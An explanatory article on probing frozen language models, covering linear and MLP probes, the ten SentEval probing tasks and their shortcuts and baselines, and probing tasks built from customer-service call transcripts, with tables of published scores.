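# Probing fine-tuned and base language models for linguistic and conversational information

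## What a probe on a frozen language model measures

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts a property of the text, such as the length of a sentence, whether its main verb is in the past tense, or which of two people is speaking. Researchers train only the probe and keep the language model frozen. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations encode the property in a form the probe can recover. Researchers often use probes to compare a model before and after further training.

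In *Towards Probing Contact Center Large Language Models*, Nathan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned general-purpose models on instructions about customer-service calls. This raised the acceptability of the models' answers, as judged by annotators, by over 48%. But probes recovered conversational and grammatical properties from the fine-tuned models about as well as from the originals, and sometimes less well. Whether these results conflict depends on what a probe score measures.

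Probing predates large language models. Belinkov (2021), in the critical survey *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the activations of a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without having syntax built in. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted classifiers at many points inside image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading without altering what they measure. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a single vector for a whole sentence preserves the sentence's length, words and word order.

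### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large models today are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. A transformer passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In the notation of *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* (Rocchetti and Ferrara), a text of $S$ tokens in a model with $N$ numbers per hidden state produces a matrix $H^{(l)}$ with $S$ rows and $N$ columns at layer $l$. To generate text, the model converts the last row of the last layer's matrix into a probability for every possible next token.

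A hidden state usually contains information about the surrounding tokens as well as its own, because the layers mix information across tokens. The architecture determines which tokens can contribute. An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5, has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. In the first stack, each hidden state can include information from words to its left and right. A decoder-only model, such as Meta's Llama, has a single stack that runs left to right, so the hidden state of a sentence's first word contains no information from the words after it.

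Most probes need one vector per sentence, which pooling produces. Nathan and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all input tokens for T5 but used only the last token's hidden state for Llama, because only the last token in Llama can attend to the entire text.

### Base models, tuned models and LoRA

Developers first pretrain a model to predict next or missing tokens in a very large body of general text. The result is a foundation model. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions and paired with the desired responses; Flan-T5 is T5 after this step. Domain instruction tuning does the same with the tasks and texts of one field, such as medicine or customer calls.

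The base model in a comparison is the model before the fine-tuning under study, which need not be a foundation model. The contact-centre models started from Flan-T5 and an instruction-tuned Llama, so comparing them with those two models isolates the effect of the contact-centre material. Comparing them with plain T5 would mix that effect with that of general instruction tuning.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in the paper *LoRA* (2021), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If a weight matrix $W_0$ turns an input $a$ into an output $h$, LoRA computes

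$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. With $n_{in}$ inputs, $n_{out}$ outputs and an inner width of $r$, they hold $r(n_{in}+n_{out})$ numbers in place of $n_{in}n_{out}$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 8, the value in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the original paper put the possible reduction at 10,000 times.

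The word "frozen" has two meanings here. LoRA training freezes the original weights and updates only the added ones. Probing freezes all the weights of the finished model, including those LoRA added, so the probe's error signal updates only the probe.

### The two kinds of probe

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio write it as

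$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ has one row of weights per label, $b$ holds one constant per label, and softmax rescales the results into positive numbers that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct labels high probability. This is a convex problem: it has no false bottoms in which training could get stuck, so a poor score is hard to blame on an unlucky start. Recent work uses much the same tool. The probe in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its readings sit beside the model's own yes-or-no answers from the same run.

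An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts one small hidden layer in between:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. It lets the probe recover properties that no straight boundary separates. Suppose a sentence is in the past tense exactly when two coordinates of its hidden state have the same sign, with all four sign combinations equally common. A linear probe cannot reliably predict the tense from these coordinates, but a small MLP probe can. Without $\phi$, the two matrices multiply into one and the probe is linear. The literature uses these labels loosely, and Nathan and colleagues, for example, call a multilayer perceptron with 50 to 200 hidden units a linear probe.

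### One sentence, from text to score

The tense task in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) is to identify the tense of the main clause's verb. For the sentence "The customer who calls every week cancelled the order," the correct label is "past", even though the present-tense "calls" comes before "cancelled".

Suppose the model is decoder-only, has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and splits the sentence into ten tokens including the full stop. The researcher runs the sentence through the frozen model once and saves the hidden states of one layer, a table of ten rows and 4,096 columns. Last-token pooling keeps only the bottom row. The probe receives only these 4,096 numbers, not the sentence itself.

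A linear probe for two labels has 8,194 adjustable numbers, and an MLP probe with 200 hidden units has about 820,000. Suppose the linear probe outputs 1.2 for past and −0.4 for present. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 83% and 17%, so the probe predicts "past". If that label is correct, training adjusts the probe's weights slightly to move the 83% closer to 100%. Conneau and colleagues provide 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for the final test. No target verb form appears in more than one set, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "cancelled" is past.

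Accuracy is the share of test sentences that the probe labels correctly. Half of the tense sentences are past and half present, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A simple non-neural classifier that uses only which words occur in the sentence reaches 77.7%, so a tense score of 80% is less impressive than its distance from 50% suggests. Errors in the labels also limit how high accuracy can be expected to go. Conneau and colleagues checked 200 of the automatically generated labels by hand and estimated that 85% were right.

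Nathan and colleagues report macro F1 instead. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 10% of turns contain overlapping speech, a probe that always predicts "no overlap" has an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of 47% (an F1 of 0.95 for one label and zero for the other). The two measures need separate baselines even when the labels are balanced. On the tense task, for example, always predicting the same label gives an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 33%.

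### A high score: encoded, but perhaps not used

A probe score is evidence that a property is encoded, meaning that a stated kind of probe can recover it from the hidden states. It is not evidence that the model uses the property, meaning that changing the property inside the model changes the model's output.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information that a model did not need for its training task. The study trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. An MLP probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained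 word vectors with which the encoders started. In a separate comparison on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the probe's tense accuracy on the simplest encoder from 83.7% to 60.1%.

These were small networks of an older design, but a similar problem applies to fine-tuned language models. Pretraining has already encoded tense in their hidden states, so a high probe score after fine-tuning may reflect only pretraining.

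Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the final hidden states of BERT, an early transformer, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes had identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but deleting that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Probes had recovered detailed part-of-speech information with 90% accuracy, and deleting it reduced word prediction accuracy to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56%, so most of the damage was specific to parts of speech.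 The probe scores of 85% and 90% barely reflected this difference. However, the deletion took place at the end of the network, and BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

The gap persists in newer models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, recovered the parent category of an organism (a dolphin is a cetacean, a cetacean is a mammal) from the hidden states of Qwen3 14B with 80% accuracy. When they pushed the hidden states along the same directions towards a different category, the model preferred that category in only 12% of cases. The figures for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B were 90% and 65%, so the gap varies a good deal between models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap among individual features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.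 They split the activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 that aligned best with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the model's last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. Tuning could therefore improve answers by changing how the model uses information already in its hidden states, and a probe for that information might show no change.

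### A low score: not recovered, but perhaps not absent

When a probe fails to predict a property, the information may be absent, or it may be there but inaccessible to the probe, as Rocchetti and Ferrara note. Early work was quick to assume it was absent. Adi and colleagues reasoned that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a sentence vector, the vector does not encode it, though they added the more important qualification "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". Elazar and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores no better than chance. That would follow if the probe could recover anything the model's later layers can, but a linear probe often cannot, because the model still has several nonlinear layers to apply.

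Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. Their general argument uses the data processing inequality: if $Y$ is computed from $X$, and $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ cannot hold more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Each layer of a network can therefore only keep or lose information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. The later layers held no more information than the pixels, but in a form that a linear probe could use much more easily.

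The same reasoning applies to a base model and its tuned version, since both compute their hidden states from the same sentence, which already determines its own length and tense. Tuning can't add to that information, but it can change how much of it survives to a given layer and token, and how easily a particular probe can extract it. Belinkov takes a compatible view of probing in general, arguing that absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations are hard to defend, but that relative claims about how extractable a property is can be made with proper controls. If the tense score drops after tuning, the model may have discarded tense, moved it to another layer or token, or kept it in a form that needs a different probe.

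## The ten SentEval tasks and the shortcuts that solve them

How to interpret a drop in a tense score also depends on the sentences and labels used to measure it. Researchers often take both from the ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues published in 2018, which are now included in the software toolkit SentEval. Conneau and Kiela (2018) built SentEval to evaluate sentence vectors on practical, or downstream, tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases and matching captions to images. The probing tasks were added later, so "a SentEval score" can refer to either kind of task.

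A good downstream score shows that a vector is useful, but rarely shows which information makes it useful. On SICK, a downstream dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier can get good accuracy just by checking for negation words. Each probing task tests one simple property, which makes such shortcuts easier to find and control, though several remain.

### Sentences from novels, labels from a parser

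Conneau and colleagues took their sentences, each 5 to 28 words long, from the Toronto Book Corpus, a collection of novels. They used the Stanford Parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to label the sentences for tree depth, top constituents, tense, subject number and object number. The labels for length and word content require only counting and matching. For the other three tasks, the researchers altered about half of the sentences, and the probe has to identify which ones. Every task has its own training, validation and test sets, the same sizes as those for tense.

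Two of the tasks use the parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones, down to single words. The tree's depth is the length of the longest path from the top to a word. The top constituents are the phrases produced by the first division.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The baseline column gives the best accuracy among four simple methods: a classifier that uses only sentence length, one that uses only which words occur, one that also uses pairs of adjacent words, and a probe on the average of the sentence's pretrained word vectors. Averaging discards word order. Most of the examples come from *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018); the Tense example is the invented sentence from the previous section.

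| Task | Group | Question | Classes | Example and label | Majority | Best simple baseline | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | surface | How long is the sentence? | 6 | "I can't wait to show you and Mr. Taylor." (9–12 words) | 20.0 | 100 (length) | 100 |
| WC (word content) | surface | Which of 1,000 listed words does it contain? | 1,000 | "She eyed him skeptically." (eyed) | 0.5 | 97.8 (words) | 100 |
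| TreeDepth | syntactic | How deep is the parse tree? | 8 | "The leaves were in various of stages of life." (10) | 17.9 | 37.1 (vectors) | 84.0 |
| TopConst | syntactic | What are the top constituents? | 20 | "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." (adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop) | 5.0 | 68.1 (vectors) | 84.0 |
| BShift (bigram shift) | syntactic | Have two adjacent words changed places? | 2 | "This is my Eve Christmas." (yes) | 50.0 | 63.8 (word pairs) | 98.0 |
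| Tense | semantic | Is the main verb past or present? | 2 | "The customer who calls every week cancelled the order." (past) | 50.0 | 89.1 (vectors) | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | semantic | Is the main subject singular or plural? | 2 | "This vacation would have to be it." (singular) | 50.0 | 82.1 (vectors) | 88.0 |
| ObjNum | semantic | Is the main direct object singular or plural? | 2 | "He received the 200 points." (plural) | 50.0 | 79.8 (vectors) | 86.5 |
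| SOMO (semantic odd man out) | semantic | Has another word replaced a noun or verb? | 2 | "Tomas surmised as well." (yes) | 50.0 | 54.2 (vectors) | 81.2 |
| CoordInv (coordination inversion) | semantic | Have the two main clauses changed places? | 2 | "I returned to my work, and Lisa headed for her office." (yes) | 50.0 | 55.7 (word pairs) | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues describe all the sets as balanced, but three of the majority scores don't fit. With balanced classes, always giving the same answer would score 16.7% on SentLen, 12.5% on TreeDepth and 0.1% on WC. Later users also disagree about the number of classes. *MLPs Compass* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists seven for TreeDepth. Anyone running the tasks should count the labels in the files and compute the majority score from them.

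The human score of 100% on the surface tasks is an assumption, since a patient person could always find the answer. For the five parser-labelled tasks, the human scores come from a hand check of 200 labels, which gave 85% for Tense. For the three tasks with altered sentences, paid online workers judged 1,000 sentences per task. After the researchers discarded unreliable workers, an average of 12 judgments per sentence remained for BShift, but only 2.9 for CoordInv and 2.5 for SOMO. Some altered sentences are still acceptable, such as a SOMO item in which a man pulls out a large round onion instead of the original cork.

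### What the controls rule out

Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could do well on TreeDepth by recovering only length. Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences to break this link. The nine-word example in the table has a depth of 10, while another of their sentences has 22 tokens and a depth of only 5. A classifier that uses only length scores 18.1%, barely above the majority score of 17.9%, so the control works well. Length still helps a little on two other tasks, where the same classifier scores 56.5% (Tense) and 9.3% (TopConst).

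*Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019) uses a different version of TreeDepth. It uses a different kind of tree, built from links between words, and a simpler way of separating tree depth from sentence length, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

In SubjNum and ObjNum, as in Tense, no target word appears in more than one of the three sets. The same is true of replacement words in SOMO, which also form word pairs with their neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs. In CoordInv, the researchers balanced the lengths of the two clauses.

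The SOMO control seems to push simple classifiers below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier that uses single words scores 38.0%, and the one that uses word pairs scores 39.9%. Scores this far below chance show that the classifiers learned a real pattern that reverses between training and testing, although Conneau and colleagues take the result as confirmation that word pairs don't give the intruder away. The rule against repeating replacements is a likely cause. If a word often appears as an intruder in the training set, it can appear in the test set only as an ordinary word, so treating it as a sign of alteration produces errors. A probe that memorises words could lose accuracy in the same way, which is another reason not to read a SOMO score near 50% as proof that the information is absent.

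### Counting tenses instead of finding the main verb

Even when the training and test sets have different target verbs, a probe can use the other verbs in the sentence. Writers seldom mix tenses within a sentence, and in 95.2% of the Tense test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common one. Word vectors contain tense information, so their average roughly reflects the most common tense in the sentence. This is how averaged word vectors reach 89.1% accuracy without information about word order.

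The sentence about the customer is an exception, because it has one verb in each tense. Only such exceptions can distinguish a model that encodes the main clause's tense from one that encodes the prevailing tense, and they make up 4.8% of the test set, or about 480 sentences. A model that encoded only the prevailing tense after fine-tuning could still score as high as 95%, well above any score in the original study. Researchers interested in the main clause's tense should report accuracy on the exceptions separately.

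The number tasks have more exceptions. The target word's number matches the most common number in the sentence in 75.9% of SubjNum sentences and 78.7% of ObjNum sentences, which leaves over 2,000 exceptions in each test set. Averaged word vectors score 82.1% on SubjNum, so they must contain some cue beyond the most common number.

TopConst has its own shortcuts. One of its classes consists of questions such as "How long before you leave us again?", which always contain a question word and often contain an auxiliary verb. A probe can guess the class from those words without any information about how the phrases fit together.

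On the two surface tasks, the simple baselines have an advantage over probes because they work from the sentence itself. Sentence length solves SentLen perfectly because length is the label. A probe has the harder task of recovering surface information from the sentence's vector, and a score of 80% shows how much it can recover.

A low WC score does not necessarily mean that the vector lacks information about the sentence's words. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder to reproduce its input sentence from the vector. A probe on this vector recovered sentence length with 99.1% accuracy but word content with only 17.5%. Reproducing a sentence requires its words, so the vector probably contains many of them in a form that the probe, a logistic regression for this task, could not recover.

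### What an untrained encoder can score

The same study tested three encoder designs, each trained in seven ways and also left untrained. One design, BiLSTM-max, uses a recurrent network that processes the sentence word by word in both directions and produces a vector at each word. Max pooling then keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the words. In the untrained version, the input word vectors are pretrained, but the weights that combine them are random.

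Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran the ten tasks on their own random BiLSTM, also with max pooling. The last column of the table gives its scores, and the other three columns come from the original study.

| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained BiLSTM-max | BiLSTM-max trained on English–German translation | Random BiLSTM of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 72.8 |
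| WC | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 94.1 |
| TreeDepth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| TopConst | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 76.2 |
| BShift | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 55.2 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 86.6 |
| SubjNum | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 84.0 |
| ObjNum | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 79.5 |
| SOMO | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 49.7 |
| CoordInv | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

Training the encoder on translation adds roughly five to ten points on six of the tasks, but only 1.3 points on Tense and 0.1 on SOMO. An untrained encoder therefore scores almost as high as a trained one on those two tasks.

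The untrained encoder's SOMO score is hard to explain. Averaged word vectors score close to chance, and the intruder can occur anywhere in the sentence, so information about position should not help. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the encoder's design must have biases that suit language. They also compared its errors with human ones. People judged 62% of the sentences to be unaltered, while the probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83% as altered. The probe correctly labelled "I didn't come here to reunite you" as altered (the original verb was "undermine"), although people found the sentence perfectly acceptable.

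There are good reasons to doubt the score of 73.3%. Of the study's 16 encoders with max pooling, 13 score between 72.4% and 73.6% on SOMO, almost regardless of training. The eight that use the BiLSTM's final state instead all score between 49.6% and 55.6%. Training should matter more if the scores reflect sensitivity to odd words. The random BiLSTM of Wieting and Kiela scored 49.7%, and InferSent, their trained encoder of similar design, scored only 53.0%. Their choice of probe doesn't explain the gap, because a logistic regression on the original untrained encoder still gives 73.0%. The two studies used different word vectors and vector sizes, but the random BiLSTM also scores 15 points lower on BShift and 11 lower on TreeDepth, which suggests a more general difference in procedure.

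Padding may be one of these shortcuts. SentEval sorts sentences by length and processes them in batches, in which shorter sentences are padded with zeros. If max pooling includes those zeros, every coordinate that was negative throughout a padded sentence becomes zero, so the vector contains information about the sentence's batch. Wieting and Kiela found that the published version of InferSent pooled over padding, which raised its scores on several downstream tasks. Among the film reviews, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive, so it helped predict the label. They did not test whether it affects SOMO. Anyone extracting hidden states for these tasks should exclude padding from the pooling and check that reordering the sentences doesn't change the scores.

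### Scores above the human bound

Errors in the parser's labels limit the score only of a model that always answers correctly. A model that makes the same mistakes as the parser can score above the human score.

Conneau and colleagues trained one group of encoders, called Seq2Tree, to produce the output of the same parser. The Seq2Tree encoder with the BiLSTM-max design scored 95.1% on both SubjNum and ObjNum, compared with human scores of 88.0% and 86.5%. The researchers concluded that it had learned to mimic the parser's errors.

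The translation encoder in the table also exceeds the bound on Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, and averaged word vectors exceed it on Tense, although neither was trained on parses. The small sample may be part of the reason. An estimate of 85% from 200 sentences has a margin of error of about five points either way, which could account for most of these smaller excesses but not for Seq2Tree's. The probe also trains on 100,000 of the parser's labels and can learn the parser's regular mistakes. A score above the bound is therefore not evidence of exceptional grammatical knowledge, and a gain near the bound may come from matching the parser more closely.

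These problems matter more for current language models than they did for the encoders of 2018. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) probed five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Marco Baroni, a co-author, had helped create the original tasks. They dropped Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum because scores were at their ceiling across the layers, which they suspected was due to spurious cues. They also dropped TreeDepth and TopConst because the results were hard to interpret, perhaps because the parser's analysis differs from how modern models process text. This removed all five tasks with parser-generated labels and left SentLen, WC, BShift, SOMO and CoordInv.

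### Surface, syntactic, semantic

Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They put Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum in the semantic group because a model that treats each word as an indivisible unit cannot use endings such as "-ed" or "-s" and must rely on what the words denote. That reason is weaker for current language models, which often split words into pieces and so can use the endings.

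Other researchers group the tasks differently. *Probing with Noise* (2022) moves Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum into a group for word forms, counts CoordInv as syntax, and puts BShift and SOMO together as tests of whether a word fits its context. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) treats WC, a surface task in the original scheme, as semantic or lexical. So a claim that fine-tuning "reduced semantic information" can depend on which scheme the researcher used.

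Averaging over all ten tasks, as in *DeCLUTR* (2020), avoids the choice of groups but loses more information. In Zhou and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for BERT, the ten scores average 67.0% at both layer 7 and layer 10. Between those layers, SentLen falls by 5.7 points, while BShift rises by 4.5 and CoordInv by 4.2. A base model and a tuned model could also have equal averages because gains on some tasks offset losses on others, so a comparison should report every task.

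### What novels can show about a model tuned on calls or clinical notes

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) point out in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* that probing data are out-of-domain by design, because they are meant to diagnose specific abilities rather than resemble the text a model will process in use. Sentences from novels can therefore help show whether domain tuning has made general properties of written English harder to recover from a model.

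The SentEval tasks cannot show how well a model encodes the same properties in its own domain. A clinical note might read "Denies chest pain," which at three words is below the suite's minimum length and has no subject for SubjNum to classify. Callers restart sentences, talk over each other and answer in single words. After tuning on calls, a model might encode tense better in calls and worse in novels, and the standard Tense task would show only the loss. The score could also stay the same despite a large gain on calls.

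SentLen, WC and BShift are the easiest tasks to rebuild from domain text, because their labels need neither human annotation nor a parser. Shatte, Kasthuriarachchy and Chetty (2021) published versions of these three tasks, plus TreeDepth and SOMO, for noisy text. A domain version of Tense or SubjNum would need a parser that works on the new text, and someone would have to check the labels by hand, as was done for the novels.

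The new sets can be much smaller than the originals. Zhu and colleagues used 1,200 sentences per class, about 1% of the original data. *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (2023) used 10,000 training and 1,000 test sentences per task. With 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about two points either way, compared with 0.6 points with 10,000. That margin is too wide for Tense, where no encoder in the original study beat averaged word vectors by 2.5 points or more.

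### How to read each score

A sensible baseline for each task is the score that a shortcut or an untrained encoder achieves, because the majority-class score is usually far too low. The BERT results below come from Zhou and colleagues, who used only the first token's hidden state. The results for ELMo, an earlier language model based on recurrent networks, come from Perone and colleagues, who averaged over all words.

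- SentLen measures how much surface detail survives, and a fall can be harmless. In the original study, it fell while translation encoders were improving at translation. But a good encoder need not lose length: ELMo scored 89.3% and also led on many downstream tasks.

- WC depends heavily on pooling. ELMo scored 88.9%, while no layer of BERT exceeded 20%. Scores are comparable only if the researcher pooled both models in the same way.

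- TreeDepth starts at 37.1%, the score of averaged word vectors. BERT's best layer reached only 35.2%, which probably reflects the use of a single token at least as much as any lack of syntax.

- TopConst starts at about 76%, the score of the random BiLSTM of 2019. With label quality estimated at 84%, that leaves little room for improvement.

- BShift starts at 63.8%, the score of the word-pair classifier, and has plenty of room above that. BERT reached 86.1% and people 98.0%. Pretraining teaches a language model which words are likely in a given context, so a high score may reflect an improbable sequence of words more than a broken rule of grammar.

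- Tense starts at 89.1%. ELMo and BERT both scored around 90%. A stable score here is weak evidence that a tuned model still encodes the tense of the main clause, unless the exceptions give the same result.

- SubjNum and ObjNum start at about 82% and 80%. They have enough exceptions for a separate score, which is more informative than the total.

- SOMO starts at 50%. ELMo reached 59.2% and BERT 64.0%, so a gain of a few points is substantial. A score near 73% from an encoder with max pooling calls for a check of the padding.

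- CoordInv starts somewhere between 63% and 68%, the range of the two untrained BiLSTMs with max pooling. BERT's best layer reached 73.8%, against 85.0% for people, so this task can still separate models that score alike on Tense.

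## Turning conversational properties into probing tasks

None of the ten SentEval tasks involves a second speaker. A sentence from a novel gets no reply and contains no silences, interruptions or mishearings. Many properties of a conversation also depend on earlier turns (a turn is one speaker's stretch of talk). In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), language models predicted the next speaker in recorded meetings better than people did, and the earlier conversation was particularly important for this.

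A probe trained on single messages can fail on conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes to detect single requests that lack the information needed for an answer. On multi-turn conversations, the same probes had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's turns reached 0.91. Among conversations at the same turn number, both scored about 0.8. A high score may therefore reflect little more than wording and position in the conversation.

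### Labels from a recorded call

Many conversational labels come from the recording rather than the transcript that the probe uses. In *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021) built probing tasks from customer-service calls and sorted them into conversational properties (disfluency, pause, overtalk, question), channel properties (speaker, turn length, turn taking) and errors made by automatic speech recognition. Nathan and colleagues later reused most of these tasks.

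Suppose a customer calls about a late parcel. The agent asks "and your order number", and the customer answers "um it's it's four four one nine". The agent says "let me pull that up", is silent for eight seconds, and adds "okay it left our depot on monday". The speech recogniser transcribes "left" as "lift". When the agent continues with "so it should arrive", the customer talks over the agent, saying "but i need it today".

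| Task | Question | Text from the call | Label | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | Is the turn disfluent? | "um it's it's four four one nine" | yes | annotators |
| Pause | Does the turn contain a silence of over five seconds? | "let me pull that up okay it lift our depot on monday" | yes | timing |
| Overtalk | Are two people talking at once? | "so it but i should need it arrive today" | yes | two audio channels, merged in time order |
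| Question | Does it ask for an entity, a description, a yes or no, or a choice? | "and your order number" | entity | annotators |
| Speaker | Is this the agent or the customer? | "let me pull that up" | agent | audio channel |
| Turn length | Will the next turn last over 30 seconds? | "and your order number", plus the turn before it | no | timing |
| Turn taking | Has the speaker finished? | "let me pull that up" | no | pause markers |
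| Token, binary | Is this word a recognition error? | "lift" | yes | comparison with a manual transcript |
| Token, multi-class | Is the error an insertion, a deletion or a substitution? | "lift" | substitution | comparison with a manual transcript |

A deleted word leaves nothing to probe, so Kumar and colleagues used the word after the gap. They also trained a probe to predict a turn's word error rate:

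$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

The agent's sentence about the depot has seven words and one error, so its rate is 14.3%.

### What the 2021 probes recovered

Each task had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 each for validation and testing, with balanced classes. Kumar and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state of the text's opening marker or, for the token tasks, of the word in question. They compared RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with two versions that were pretrained further, Chat-RoBERTa on written dialogues and ASRoBERTa on transcripts of 960 hours of general speech and 1,000 hours of real calls. This further pretraining consisted of filling in hidden words and used no task labels.

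The baseline in the table is a regression on sequences of one to four words from the text. The last column gives the scores after fine-tuning the language model itself on each task. All scores are macro F1 in percent.

| Task | Word sequences | RoBERTa | Chat-RoBERTa | ASRoBERTa | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfluency | 66.6 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| Pause | 70.1 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
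| Overtalk | 60.9 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 95.5 |
| Question | 69.5 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Speaker | 79.8 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Turn length | 65.3 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| Turn taking | 58.3 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Token, binary | 54.3 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Insertion | 50.3 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Deletion | 49.3 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Substitution | 41.3 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |

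Kumar and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone lets a model encode pauses, overtalk and speaker roles well. ASRoBERTa does have the best score of the three frozen models on every task, but some of the models' scores are less impressive when compared with the baseline. RoBERTa falls below the baseline on disfluency, speaker and turn length, and barely exceeds it on question type. ASRoBERTa's overtalk score is 24 points above the baseline, but its speaker score of 84.0 is only about four points above. With 2,000 test examples, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so ASRoBERTa's 1.2-point lead over Chat-RoBERTa on turn taking could be noise.

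The same study reports a loss of grammatical information, which it measured differently. In a dependency analysis, each word attaches to the word it depends on, as "four" attaches to "parcels" in "four parcels". The researchers checked whether the model's attention, the weights it uses to mix information between tokens, pointed from one word to the other. The share of correct links was 34.9% for Chat-RoBERTa and 31.4% for ASRoBERTa. For links between numbers and nouns, the shares were 78.6% and 54.2%.

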